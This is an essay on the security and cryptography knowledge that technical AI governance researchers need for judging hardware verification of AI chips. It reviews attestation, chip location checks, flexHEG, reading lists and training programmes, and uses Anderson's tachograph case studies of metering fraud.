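# Learning security and cryptography for technical AI governance: textbooks, hardware courses and capture-the-flag practice

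## What does an AI governance researcher need to be able to judge?

Technical AI governance is the part of AI governance that relies on engineering, computer science and mathematics. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines it as technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI. It can show where AI needs rules, help officials choose between rules, and provide ways to enforce them.

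One branch of the field is verification, or checking whether somebody else is keeping to a rule. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the party trying to show that it complies the Prover and the party examining the evidence the Verifier. The two may be a company and a regulator, or two rival states. A verification claim is a statement that some evidence lets the Verifier check a fact about the Prover's AI chips, models or training, even if the Prover tries to cheat.

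That last condition brings in computer security. A power meter on a data centre works well enough while the owner wants it to read correctly, but judging whether it would still work if the owner were hiding a training run takes knowledge of security and cryptography. Many of the people who assess AI policy come from policy work or machine learning and have never studied these subjects. Reuel and colleagues match their open problems to readers' backgrounds. They list anti-tamper hardware only under hardware engineering, and chip location under hardware engineering and cryptography. Their list for applied machine learning contains no verification problems. People from other backgrounds have to learn security from textbooks, university courses, laboratory exercises or competitions. The right choice depends on what they need to be able to do afterwards.

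### Basic security terms

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file of any size. Anyone can compute it, and changing one letter in the file gives a completely different hash. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly make two files with the same hash. A *digital signature* is made with a private key that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The signature shows only that, and much of hardware verification depends on who might get hold of the private key.

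In *attestation*, a device hashes the software it is running and signs the result, so that a distant party can compare the hash with the one it expects. Altered software could report the hash of the unaltered version, so the process has to start from something a cheat cannot change. This is the *root of trust*, usually some permanent code and a key inside the chip. Everyone has to take it on trust because nothing beneath it checks it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the body that writes the internet's technical standards, describes a machine whose read-only code hashes the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) before running it. The bootloader then hashes the core of the operating system, and so on.

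A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Two well-known kinds of attack get around such protections without breaking the underlying mathematics. A *side channel* is information that leaks through physical or timing behaviour, such as the power a chip draws while it uses a secret key. *Fault injection* means disturbing a chip so that it makes a mistake the attacker can use. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe the usual case in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. An attacker replaces a chip's built-in software, then disturbs the voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the software's signature, and an unprotected chip accepts the forgery.

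*Capture the flag* (CTF) is a way to practise such things. An organiser hides a string, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program or device, and whoever exploits the flaw can read the flag.

### The main kinds of proposal

The most direct proposal is to have AI chips attest to their own work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what a developer might show a regulator this way without handing over the model: that a particular safety evaluation ran and gave a particular result, that training did not use a prohibited dataset, or that total computation stayed under a threshold.

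Other proposals put the hardware in a tamper-evident enclosure, which has seals or sensors that show an inspector whether somebody has opened it. Petrie and Aarne think this is enough for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. Tamper evidence deters a cheat who wants to stay hidden, but not a state that has decided to break an agreement openly. A promise about *future* use therefore also needs tamper response, which means the device must disable itself before the attacker gets in.

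Chip location checks are the proposal closest to becoming law, because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. A trusted "landmark" server sends a signal to the chip, and the chip returns an authenticated reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the server sends its signal is at most 150*t* kilometres away. For example, a chip that answers a server in Malaysia within 4 milliseconds is within 600 kilometres of it. Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that the delay lets officials "rule out that the chip is further away". A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested.

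Cryptographic proofs about training don't require trust in the chip. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the Verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so a developer could in principle prove that it carried out a training step correctly without revealing the model. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, whereas a TEE requires trust in its vendor. However, producing these proofs is slow. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a data-centre chip needs two to four minutes to prove a single step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, though checking a finished proof takes seconds at most.

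Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) combine several of these ideas. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design drawn up for ARIA, a British public research funder. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, has access to the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and can encrypt and sign what leaves. Many such devices can pool their records, so that a developer could show that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact amount. If anybody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the signing key. On a stricter setting, it also blows microscopic fuses and ruins the chip.

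The guarantees are "flexible" because authorised parties, perhaps the chip's owner or a group of states, can load new rules into the guarantee processor. The processor can then block forbidden work, such as a very large unlicensed training run, as well as record it. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, so that rivals can search it for back doors. They call it "technically quite ambitious" and expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. Even a perfect version could not determine whether someone using AI to look for weaknesses in a computer system means to repair or exploit them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built the components into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to replace the others in frontier AI development.

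Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip counting of computation and proofs of training, are the least mature.

### Taking a claim apart

Each of these proposals makes a claim with the same five parts: the fact to be shown, the evidence for it, the party who may cheat, the component that the Verifier must trust, and what remains if that component fails. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that one of its servers is running a safety test they agreed on, and offers an attestation report as evidence.

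The *fact* that attestation establishes is narrow. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, describes attestation as a way to verify that a workload runs unmodified in a genuine TEE. The regulator learns that a program with a certain hash is running. It does not learn whether the test is any good, or, unless the report also covers the model's hash, whether the model under test is the one that customers get. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking the chip uses that a party has declared from checking that it has no undeclared ones. An attestation report helps with the declared server but gives no information about a data centre that the developer never mentioned.

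The *evidence* is a message signed by the chip. The regulator first sends the chip a fresh random number, so that the developer can't replay an old report. The chip then signs a message containing that number and the hashes of its built-in software and the test program. The regulator checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer vouches for, then compares the hashes with its own copies.

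The *party who may cheat* is the developer, so security claims based on commercial uses of attestation can be badly wrong here. Cloud companies deployed attestation to protect customers who share machines with strangers. The developer in this example has the machine in its own building and has plenty of time to take it apart, perhaps with a state's resources. Ansari considers the gap between existing attestation and a version that would resist such an opponent substantial but narrowing.

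The *component to trust* is the root of trust. On Nvidia's H100 chip, according to Ansari, this is a set of keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. A TEE in the server's main processor verifies the H100's reports, so the security of that processor also matters. The honesty of both manufacturers matters too, and a rival state might not be willing to assume it.

Proposals most easily skip the possibility that the developer extracts an attestation key, which would let it sign whatever report the regulator hopes to see. Researchers have extracted such keys from Intel processors. SecurityWeek reports that their attack, TEE.fail, needs physical access to the machine, and the equipment costs under $1,000, according to Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs*. After a successful attack, the hash function and the signature scheme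 still work, but the report is worthless. Reports that the regulator stored before the theft are still trustworthy, but the regulator is unlikely to know when the theft happened.

*What remains* must therefore come from outside the chip. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features on the chip, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Independence matters because a second attested server of the same make adds little when the same attack defeats both, whereas an employee can report a violation without relying on any key. Baker and colleagues warn that the technical layers will probably be open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

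### Judgment and vocabulary

Give two people the same page of a verification proposal. One can restate it correctly, explain what a root of trust is, and follow a specialist's reply. That is vocabulary. The other can do all this and also write down answers to four questions, which a specialist could then mark as right or wrong:

1. Which assumption carries the claim?
2. Who could break it: a company, a criminal group, only a state?
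3. At what cost?
4. What still holds afterwards?

The second ability is judgment. Ansari complains that in most of the governance literature, writers invoke "cryptographic attestation" or "hardware kill switches" without asking whether anyone can build them, how soon, for how much money and against which attacker. Ansari offers no count to support this, and there are exceptions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) drew on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, and names resistance to tampering by state-level attackers as an open challenge. Still, the habit Ansari describes is recognisable.

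The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks on advanced AI chips, but whether these are feasible is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

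Knowing the vocabulary lets a researcher follow this dispute but not settle it. With the four questions, a researcher can at least see that "feasible" covers two claims: that a chip can answer a signal, and that the answer shows the chip is where it should be. The second claim assumes that the key is still inside the chip, because the signal locates the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, points out that an adversary with physical access may be able to extract the key. A smuggler could then leave it in a small box in Malaysia and ship the chip elsewhere. The price of TEE.fail suggests that equipment need not be the obstacle, though that figure is for server processors and may not apply to a key inside an AI chip. Physical inspection would still work if the key had been extracted. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University's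 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), accordingly recommends signal checks, with inspections to follow up leads. It concludes that the system would generate such leads and impose costs on smugglers but has "significant shortcomings", which is a more modest and more believable claim than the word "tracking" suggests.

Sometimes it is hard to tell which fact a proof establishes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a model's score on a set of test texts, though its title calls this a zero-knowledge proof of training. The developer first commits to its model by publishing a fingerprint that binds it to one set of weights, the numbers that make up the model. The auditor then picks the test texts, too late for the developer to tune the model to them, and the developer proves the committed model's score. In symbols, the proof establishes that *v* = *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*S*)),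 where θ stands for the weights, *f*<sub>θ</sub> for the model with those weights, *S* for the texts, *L* for the scoring rule and *v* for the score. The equation does not include the training run, so a developer that had used forbidden data, or ten times the permitted computation, could still produce a valid proof. Liang and colleagues state this limit and give their threat model, which specifies who the attacker is and what that attacker can do. However, someone who reads only the title might well cite the work in support of a limit on training computation, for which it provides no evidence.

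Vocabulary is still worth learning. Birkholz and colleagues call common terminology "vital" if systems from many vendors are to work together, and they draw a distinction that is useful for judging systems. Trust is a choice somebody makes about a system, while trustworthiness is a quality of the system. Knowing the terms also prevents misreading. The Chip Security Act would allow "company attestations" as one way to track chips, but "attestations" there appears to mean a firm's own assurances, with no signing chip involved. Specialists hold much of the relevant knowledge, which is why Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for their report. A researcher who can ask a hardware engineer whether every chip has its own attestation key, and can follow the answer, can rely on the engineer's judgment on that point, which is a sensible approach to many questions.

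## What do existing AI governance reading lists and programmes ask people to study?

A newcomer who wants to assess verification claims will probably start with the reading lists and courses that people in AI governance recommend. These explain well why someone would want to check what happens on AI chips, but they contain very little security or cryptography. The field's practical programmes cover more, although the most hands-on one is for people who already have technical skills.

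### Reading lists and courses

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies how states could agree to halt the development of superintelligent AI and check that everyone complies. The team ran a research fellowship in 2026, and in September it published two reading lists it had prepared for the fellows, one on how to do research and the other on earlier work in the field. The team calls them its best guess at how to spend the "first couple dozen or so hours" after an introductory AI safety course, but says they are not especially polished and may not be kept up to date. A couple of dozen hours is reasonable for learning the main proposals, but leaves little time for learning a technical subject as well.

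Lennart Heim, who researches compute (the computing power that AI needs), compiled a much longer list called *Transformative AI and Compute*. It has more than 150 entries on subjects such as the chip supply chain, export controls and forecasting. Heim last revised it substantially in November 2023 and made minor updates in 2024. The list includes no textbook on security or cryptography. Four entries are technical papers on hardware security, and about a dozen more are policy papers, machine learning papers or podcasts that draw on security ideas. By comparison, about twenty entries cover export controls.

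The four technical papers would not help much with a verification claim. Three are about stopping people from using a neural network without its owner's permission. In verification, the owner is the one who may cheat, and a defence that works well against thieves may do nothing against the owner. The fourth paper is about tracing chips with a physical unclonable function, which turns tiny manufacturing differences into a fingerprint for each chip.

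The other dozen or so are closer to the subject. One is *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* by Yonadav Shavit, which Heim considers one of the most thorough proposals for monitoring compute. In Shavit's scheme, AI chips regularly record a hash of the model weights in their memory, and inspectors can use the records to check what the developer says about a training run. To judge whether the chip's owner could switch off or falsify the recording, a reader would also need to know how people attack chips. A 2024 RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues, also on the list, is probably a better place to start on that question, since it covers threats to such mechanisms, likely methods of attack and available protections.

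Heim puts information security in a "bonus" section at the end, with a career guide, a forum post and a podcast. It is included for a good reason, since limits on access to compute won't work if people can hack into a cluster and misuse it. Heim also guesses that detailed knowledge of AI chip architecture is "probably not relevant for most projects". That may be right for most people who work on compute policy, but it is less likely to be right for somebody assessing a claim about what a chip can attest.

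*AI hardware*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends 16 further things to read, watch or listen to. Three are papers that discuss security mechanisms for governing chips, and none is a security or cryptography textbook. This gap is strange because the guide lists hardware security and cryptography among the kinds of knowledge that look promising for this career.

BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is a free online course with six units of readings, exercises and small-group discussions. It requires no technical qualification, and BlueDot says it focuses on policy, coordination and institutional decisions. None of the unit titles in the outline on the page for *The Proposal Landscape* mentions security; they include "State of Play at the Frontier" and "Contested Questions in AI Governance". The 34 readings on five pages from units 3 to 5 include no security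 or cryptography text. Five of them relate to verification: a verification plan, a summary of MIRI's proposed treaty, and papers on compute governance, auditing and distributed training.

The exercises are more promising than the readings. In *Face off*, BlueDot asks students to compare two plans for international control of AI: Plan S, a moratorium on frontier development, and Plan A, which lets development continue under verified safety conditions. Students have to find each plan's "hardest dependency" and "most consequential failure mode", which is very close to asking which assumption a verification claim depends on and what happens when that assumption fails. However, BlueDot allows 50 minutes for all the required readings on the exercise's page, and students read only the summary of the verification plan. A good student could correctly name verification as Plan A's hardest dependency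 but would struggle to say who could defeat it or what resources they would need.

BlueDot sets similar questions elsewhere. For *Visions of Victory*, students read a CSET report that examines the assumptions behind five American governance proposals, including the assumption that the mechanism would work at all. The readings in *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* are about what happens if AI greatly speeds up research. In the exercise that follows, students take the governance approach they like best, find the first point at which it would fail in such a world, and try to repair it. They must also say what authority, information and capacity the repair would need. This is good practice in looking for weak points, and policy courses would benefit from more of it. But BlueDot lists compute governance among the "optional routes", so a student can finish the exercise without thinking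 about chips.

One reading does directly raise a technical problem for verification. On the page *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?*, BlueDot assigns part of a paper on how distributed training erodes compute governance. If a developer spreads a training run across many small sites, inspectors who watch only the large data centres may miss it. Readers can understand this and many other objections to verification proposals without any cryptography, and the existing courses prepare them reasonably well for such objections.

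The last column of the counts below includes anything in which verification or the security of AI systems is a substantial part of the subject.

| Source | Items counted | Security or cryptography textbooks | Technical hardware-security papers | Other items that draw on security ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heim | More than 150 | 0 | 4 | About 12 |
| BlueDot Impact, five pages from units 3 to 5 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
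| 80,000 Hours, AI hardware guide | 16 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The sources also recommend one another. 80,000 Hours recommends BlueDot's course in one guide and Heim's list in another, and Heim links back to several 80,000 Hours guides and podcasts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper, is on Heim's list, among 80,000 Hours' top recommendations and among BlueDot's optional readings. Someone who follows the links will meet the same few papers several times, which helps them learn a shared vocabulary but does little to show whether the shared assumptions are true.

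University courses can have the same gap even when they have a technical component. Stanford's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) has computer scientists among its teachers, including Anka Reuel, lead author of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. For students outside the law school, 30% of the grade comes from a "technical governance lab", in which they choose a capability such as deception, criticise the existing tests for it and design a better one. This helps them judge the safety test behind an attestation report, but not decide whether to believe the report.

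### Mentored projects and workshops

Research projects let people spend longer on a single question. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with mentors. In autumn 2025, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla worked with Onni Aarne, one of the researchers behind flexHEG, on standards for using the security features of data-centre hardware to check claims about AI. Ruiloba Portilla's resulting report, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (2025), lists 84 standards and specifications and rates 46 as highly relevant.

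It also explains the difference between *secure boot* and remote attestation, which anybody assessing a verification claim should know. Secure boot makes a device refuse software that its manufacturer has not approved. The manufacturer creates a pair of keys, stores the public key in the device's read-only memory, and keeps the private key to sign each version of the built-in software. Whenever the device starts, it checks the signature against the public key. The device holds no secret, so the designer only has to stop an attacker from overwriting the public key. For remote attestation, the chip itself must hold a private key.

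If a laboratory reads out everything stored in a chip, attestation fails completely because the laboratory now has the private key. Secure boot still works, since it relies on a public key that was never secret, although fault injection might get past it. When a proposal relies on "hardware security features", the phrase could refer to either mechanism, so a researcher needs to ask which.

Ruiloba Portilla also notes that TrustZone-A, the version of Arm's TEE found in many mobile devices, has no built-in attestation. A device with a TEE therefore can't necessarily prove anything to a distant party. A root of trust built into hardware is harder to tamper with, but designers can't easily repair a flaw in it later. Putting it in the device's built-in software makes it easier for both designers and attackers to change. Ruiloba Portilla recommends keeping the root of trust as small and simple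 as possible.

All of this comes from documents, and a standard describes how a device ought to behave. The project did not involve testing whether any device meets its standard or resists attack. Several notes in the appendix also appear next to the wrong entries. For example, the note beside CycloneDX, a format for listing the components of a product, is about how Arm's processors isolate programs. A reader who only recognises the terms may copy this mistake, which is obvious to anyone who knows what both things are.

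MIRI's fellowship offered longer and better-supported projects. According to *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025), fellows would work full time for eight weeks on a stipend of $1,200 a week. They would spend the first week choosing a project and the other seven carrying it out with the team's guidance. Brewer and Barnett gave eight example projects, and at least three of them need real security judgment:

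- One asks which hardware signals and side-channel measurements can distinguish AI training from other heavy computation when the chip's owner is trying to disguise it.
- Another asks whether current AI chips really are too insecure for remote verification, as people commonly assume, or whether they might be good enough with additions such as video surveillance.
- A third concerns interconnect limits, which would cap the rate at which a group of chips can exchange data with the outside. Training a large model normally requires a great many chips to exchange data quickly, so the cap would stop an owner from joining small groups into a large training cluster.

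The second project is particularly valuable because it tests an assumption that many people in the field repeat. If the assumption is wrong, states could verify an agreement without waiting years for new chips. To find out, a fellow would have to work out which attacks are possible on current chips and which of those a camera would reveal. A camera might show somebody opening a server, but it would not reveal an attack over the network.

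The mechanism in the third project is simple but still depends on security. The cap works only if all the data leaving the group passes through the limited connection. An owner who could add a hidden cable or replace the device that enforces the cap would defeat it. Brewer and Barnett therefore ask for the project to include "security assumptions". Yet they describe strong applicants as people with experience in research or policy who care about existential risk and can work independently, and do not mention a background in security.

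MIRI's blog lists later work on these questions. In May 2026 the team published a survey of side channels in data centres and of defences that could be added to existing buildings. In June it published a fellowship project on using TEEs for verification, and in July a SPAR project on interconnect limits. MIRI does not plan another fellowship in the near future, so newcomers can use its reading lists but cannot currently get supervision through the fellowship.

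The Hardware Assurance Programme in Cambridge, England, is the most practical of these options. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised the 2026 programme as six days building verification mechanisms for AI chips with experts from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and industry. Participants would work on tamper-evident enclosures, attestation protocols and inference verification, then present their projects to practitioners. The organisers offered a £1,500 stipend, travel, food and accommodation, and possibly up to $10,000 for follow-on work. These details come from a description the board labels as AI-generated.

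*Inference verification* means checking which computations took place when a model answered its users. One way is to record the requests and answers, then rerun a random sample on hardware that the inspector trusts. If the developer secretly used a different model, the answers should not match. But honest answers may not match exactly either, because small differences between chips and in the order of calculations can change the results. The inspector therefore has to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate, and a dishonest developer can try to stay just below that limit. Ruiloba Portilla lists honest mismatches as a limitation of rerunning, along with the risk that the developer supplies malicious code.

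Trying to build such a system should teach people a lot about where it can fail. But the programme was for 20 engineers, researchers and technical students from hardware security, cryptography, machine learning systems and networking, who would already know parts of the subject. A policy researcher would have little chance of a place and might not get much out of the six days. The advertisement describes the organisers' plans, so it doesn't show how much the participants learned or whether any of their mechanisms worked.

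### How much technical depth do people need?

80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* says that many roles need less technical expertise than people assume, and that the ability to explain technical ideas clearly to non-experts often matters more than being at the research frontier. Even a bachelor's degree in computer science can be highly valued in Washington. But 80,000 Hours also names hardware and information security as two areas where deep expertise is "unusually valuable" for governance work. Its hardware guide says that the most needed expertise takes some years of studying or working with hardware.

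These statements are compatible if they apply to different jobs. 80,000 Hours uses the American chip export rules of October 2022 to illustrate the need for technical people. The rules restricted chips above a certain performance threshold, and within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification altered just enough to fall below it. An official who understood chip specifications could have predicted this. That official would not have needed to know how to catch a company lying about its chips, because Nvidia had followed the rule as written.

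A verification claim has to hold up even when a party lies, and a modest technical background helps much less with checking that. Someone who knows what a chip does in normal use may not know what an attacker could make it do with a soldering iron and several months. People who explain security to policymakers need this knowledge too. 80,000 Hours wants people who can tell a senator's staff why model weights are hard to secure, but someone who can't test a security claim may spread a mistaken one by explaining it clearly.

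The person explaining can ask a specialist, which often works, but specialists in the relevant areas have been scarce. 80,000 Hours estimated that in mid-2023 the equivalent of about 10 to 20 full-time people were working on compute governance because of existential risk, not counting those doing forecasts. It added that the group had no expert on some aspects of AI hardware. An essay by AI Safety Fundamentals, updated in April 2023, said that no more than a handful of people were doing technical work on hardware engineering for AI governance. Both estimates are more than three years old and rest on informal counts, so they are weak evidence of how many specialists there are now.

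Relying on specialists also takes some knowledge. AI Safety Fundamentals considers whether people without expertise could hire or fund others to do the technical work, and answers that expertise may make it much easier to judge proposals, candidates and results. Similarly, a policy researcher who gets conflicting opinions from two specialists about whether a chip's key is safe needs to ask both what equipment they assume the attacker has, and to recognise when they have answered different questions, but does not need to be able to extract the key.

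Many of the people who assess verification proposals need to learn more about security than the reading lists cover in a couple of dozen hours, but most of them will not spend several years in the hardware industry designing chips. AI Safety Fundamentals has the most practical suggestion for them, which is to take an introductory course in engineering or information security and see how it goes.

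## What does a security engineering textbook teach?

A textbook is the cheapest way to follow that advice. Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2020) is a good one to start with and is free to download. Anderson worked on aircraft electronics, bank security and electricity meters before becoming an academic at Cambridge. He found the existing textbooks too narrow because they concentrated on operating systems or the theory of cryptography, while many real failures came from people using protections inappropriately. He thought security engineers should study real cases, just as doctors see hundreds of patients after learning anatomy and pharmacy.

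Many of his chapters therefore explain how a system worked, how people cheated it, and who had a reason to stop them. When he wrote up cases for the first edition, he found that the incentives of the people involved were often central to the story. The computer scientist Alex Groce, reviewing the second edition, sums up the subject as "software engineering with a bad guy" and adds that the book won't teach anybody to write safer code.

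Anderson examines a system under four headings: policy (what it is meant to achieve), mechanism (the locks, ciphers and seals), assurance (how far anyone can rely on them) and incentives. In his example of airport screening, the mechanism is weak because scanners miss some knives and explosives, and assurance is poor because screeners find less than half of the real weapons people carry through. Screening continues because of incentives, since most governments prefer measures the public can see. Anderson says the United States spent billions on screening passengers, while $100 million spent on stronger cockpit doors removed most of the risk.

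### The chapters closest to verification

The publisher O'Reilly lists *Security Engineering, 3rd Edition* at 1,232 pages and almost 44 hours of reading. The eight of its 29 chapters most relevant to verification total about 270 pages, or nine to ten hours at the same speed.

| Chapter | Pages (approx.) | Question to ask about a verification claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Who Is the Opponent? | 46 | Who would cheat, and with what resources? |
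| 4. Protocols | 26 | Could a different device be giving the answer? |
| 8. Economics | 38 | Who pays for the protection, and who suffers if it fails? |
| 14. Monitoring and Metering | 32 | What can the owner alter before the meter records it? |
| 15. Nuclear Command and Control | 20 | How can rivals use a device that neither would trust the other to build? |
| 16. Security Printing and Seals | 22 | Who applies the seal, and who checks it? |
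| 18. Tamper Resistance | 40 | What can an attacker do without opening the case? |
| 28. Assurance and Sustainability | 44 | Who tested the device, and how hard did they try? |

Chapter 2 covers spies, criminals, hobbyist hackers and online abusers. The pages on the American, Chinese and Russian intelligence services are the most relevant here, because the party cheating on an international agreement may be a state.

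In the protocols chapter, Anderson tells a story about MiG fighters getting past air defences. The defences identify a friendly aircraft by sending it a random challenge that only an aircraft with the right secret key can answer. In the story, the MiGs passed the challenge to their own side, who sent it to one of the defenders' bombers and relayed the bomber's correct answer back. Groce says the story turned out to be too good to be true, though similar things probably happened in other wars. The same trick could work against attestation. A developer could forward the regulator's random number to another genuine chip that is running the approved program, so the regulator also needs to know which machine answered.

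The main idea from economics also appears in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), where Anderson says that things often fail because one party pays for protection and another bears the risk. AI chips have this problem. The manufacturer would have to pay for tamper resistance meant to constrain its customers, and everyone else would bear the harm if it failed.

### How truck drivers beat the tachograph

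A tachograph records a truck's speed and its driver's working hours. European countries require one because tired drivers cause many accidents. The driver has the device in the cab and often wants it to understate his speed or hours, so he is in much the same position as an AI developer monitored through its own chips.

In later paper-based tachographs, a sensor in the gearbox sends electrical pulses as the truck moves, and a stylus draws the speed on a paper chart that turns once a day. In *Monitoring and Metering*, Anderson breaks down 1,060 convictions of drivers and operators from before digital tachographs arrived. About 70% involved no tampering. In the standard trick, a company runs one truck a day in each direction between Dundee and Southampton, which are about ten hours apart. No driver may legally do that journey every day, so the company should employ four drivers, but it employs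 only two. They meet halfway at Penrith, swap trucks, put in new charts and drive home. Each driver then has two accurate charts for the day. If an inspector stops him, he shows only one chart per day, as if he had spent every other night in Penrith.

About another 20% of the convictions were for interfering with the power or the pulses that reach the tachograph. Unscrewing the gearbox sensor by a tenth of an inch stops the pulses, so the truck appears to be parked. Garages therefore fix the sensor in place with a wire and a lead seal, but drivers bribe the fitter to wrap the wire in the wrong direction so that it loosens without breaking. Other drivers put in a blown fuse. One manufacturer tried to prevent this by putting the anti-lock brakes on the same fuse, but many drivers chose to drive without anti-lock brakes.

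Only about 6% of the convictions involved the instrument itself, and under 1% involved a hidden gadget that lets the driver use a key fob to reduce the recorded speed. These figures cover only people who were caught. The gadget is extremely hard to find, and Anderson reports that it was believed to be much more widely used.

The European Union then replaced the paper charts with smartcards, which became compulsory in new trucks in 2006. Britain's transport department had hired Anderson in 1998 to work out what would go wrong. In *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, he predicted wholesale forgery of smartcards and "system-level manipulation". His later account supports the second prediction more clearly than the first. While old and new trucks were both on the road, a driver could record five hours a day on a paper chart and five on a card, with no second chart to produce by mistake.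 Drivers also borrowed genuine cards from friends or got a second one in another country, so they had little need to forge any.

The EU required the sensor to encrypt its pulses in order to defeat the key-fob gadget. Cheats then moved the sensor from the gearbox to a box of electromagnets that imitates one, so the sensor encrypts false pulses and the tachograph accepts them. Encryption protects the pulses in transit, but the sensor cannot detect that it has left the gearbox. Trucks registered from 2012 need an extra motion sensor, and those registered since June 2019 also record their satellite position every few hours.

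Inspectors also lost useful detail in the switch to digital. An experienced inspector could often sense that a paper trace was wrong, whereas the digital device only showed whether the driver had broken the rules. Germany had wanted a card with enough memory for detailed records, but France insisted on a smartcard after lobbying from its smartcard industry.

Anderson concludes that the change was no improvement overall. Nobody has collected comparative fraud figures, so his conclusion rests largely on the opinions of officials, who say that unrealistic journeys are about as easy to spot as before and the cheating devices are harder to find. In Britain a change in the law made more difference. Foreign drivers often ignored court summonses, and in March 2018 officers gained the power to fine them at the roadside for past offences in their records. The number of fines rose almost tenfold, although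 this doesn't show that drivers cheated less.

### The same attacks on a chip that counts its own work

Suppose a treaty limits the computation in a training run, and every AI chip counts its operations and signs the total. On-chip counting is still immature, so there is no record of how owners would cheat it, but the tachograph suggests several places to look for weaknesses.

One weak point is what the counter measures. If it relies on a clock or on signals from another part of the chip, the owner may be able to slow or block those signals. If it counts only the kinds of arithmetic that training normally uses, a developer might train with another kind. In either case, the false total would have a valid signature.

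Procedures may be easier to exploit. A developer could split one training run between two companies, so that each reports a true total below the limit. To catch this, someone has to collect both reports and recognise that they describe the same run. A developer could also mix metered chips with older ones that have no meter. The tachograph changeover took fourteen years, and Petrie and Aarne's estimate for AI chips is shorter but still leaves plenty of time to mix old and new chips.

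A truck driver can destroy his card with the truck's own 24-volt supply and drive legally for 15 days while he waits for a new one. Static electricity ruins perhaps 1% of cards a year anyway, so prosecutors can't easily prove that he did it on purpose. AI chips also break in normal use, so an agreement would have to say how many chips must stop reporting to justify an inspection.

Repair access is another weakness. Mechanics have special cards for calibrating tachographs, and someone who uses one to turn back the clock can make days of records unreadable. If the manufacturer of an AI chip keeps similar access for repairs, the security of the count depends on everyone who has that access.

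The tachograph also controls the truck's speed limiter, so a driver who only wants to go faster has a reason to falsify his hours as well. Anderson calls this a design error. The flexHEG guarantee processor can similarly both record work and block it, so an owner who only wants to escape a block would have a reason to attack the records too. This added risk may be acceptable if it makes the device simpler, but the designers should explain why.

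Electricity companies check prepayment meters by comparing the reading on a cable that supplies perhaps 30 houses with the credit those households have bought. A gap may mean theft, but customers hoard credit and meter readers lie about when they took a reading, so the comparison only provides leads for investigators. Comparing a data centre's power use with the work its chips report would probably also provide only leads.

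Digital metering worked much better for postage. By 1990 the US Postal Service had lost over $100 million, and its analysts found that the main problem was bulk mailers who bribed postal staff to let in truckloads of unpaid mail. The new printed postage marks carry a digital signature and the sender's and recipient's postcodes, so inspectors at sorting offices can check whether sampled items are on a sensible route. Anderson leaves it as a research question why digital metering succeeded for postage and the tachograph did not. One likely reason is that mail passes through the postal service's own buildings. AI training is more like trucking, because it happens in buildings that the developer controls.

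### Devices for rivals who don't trust each other

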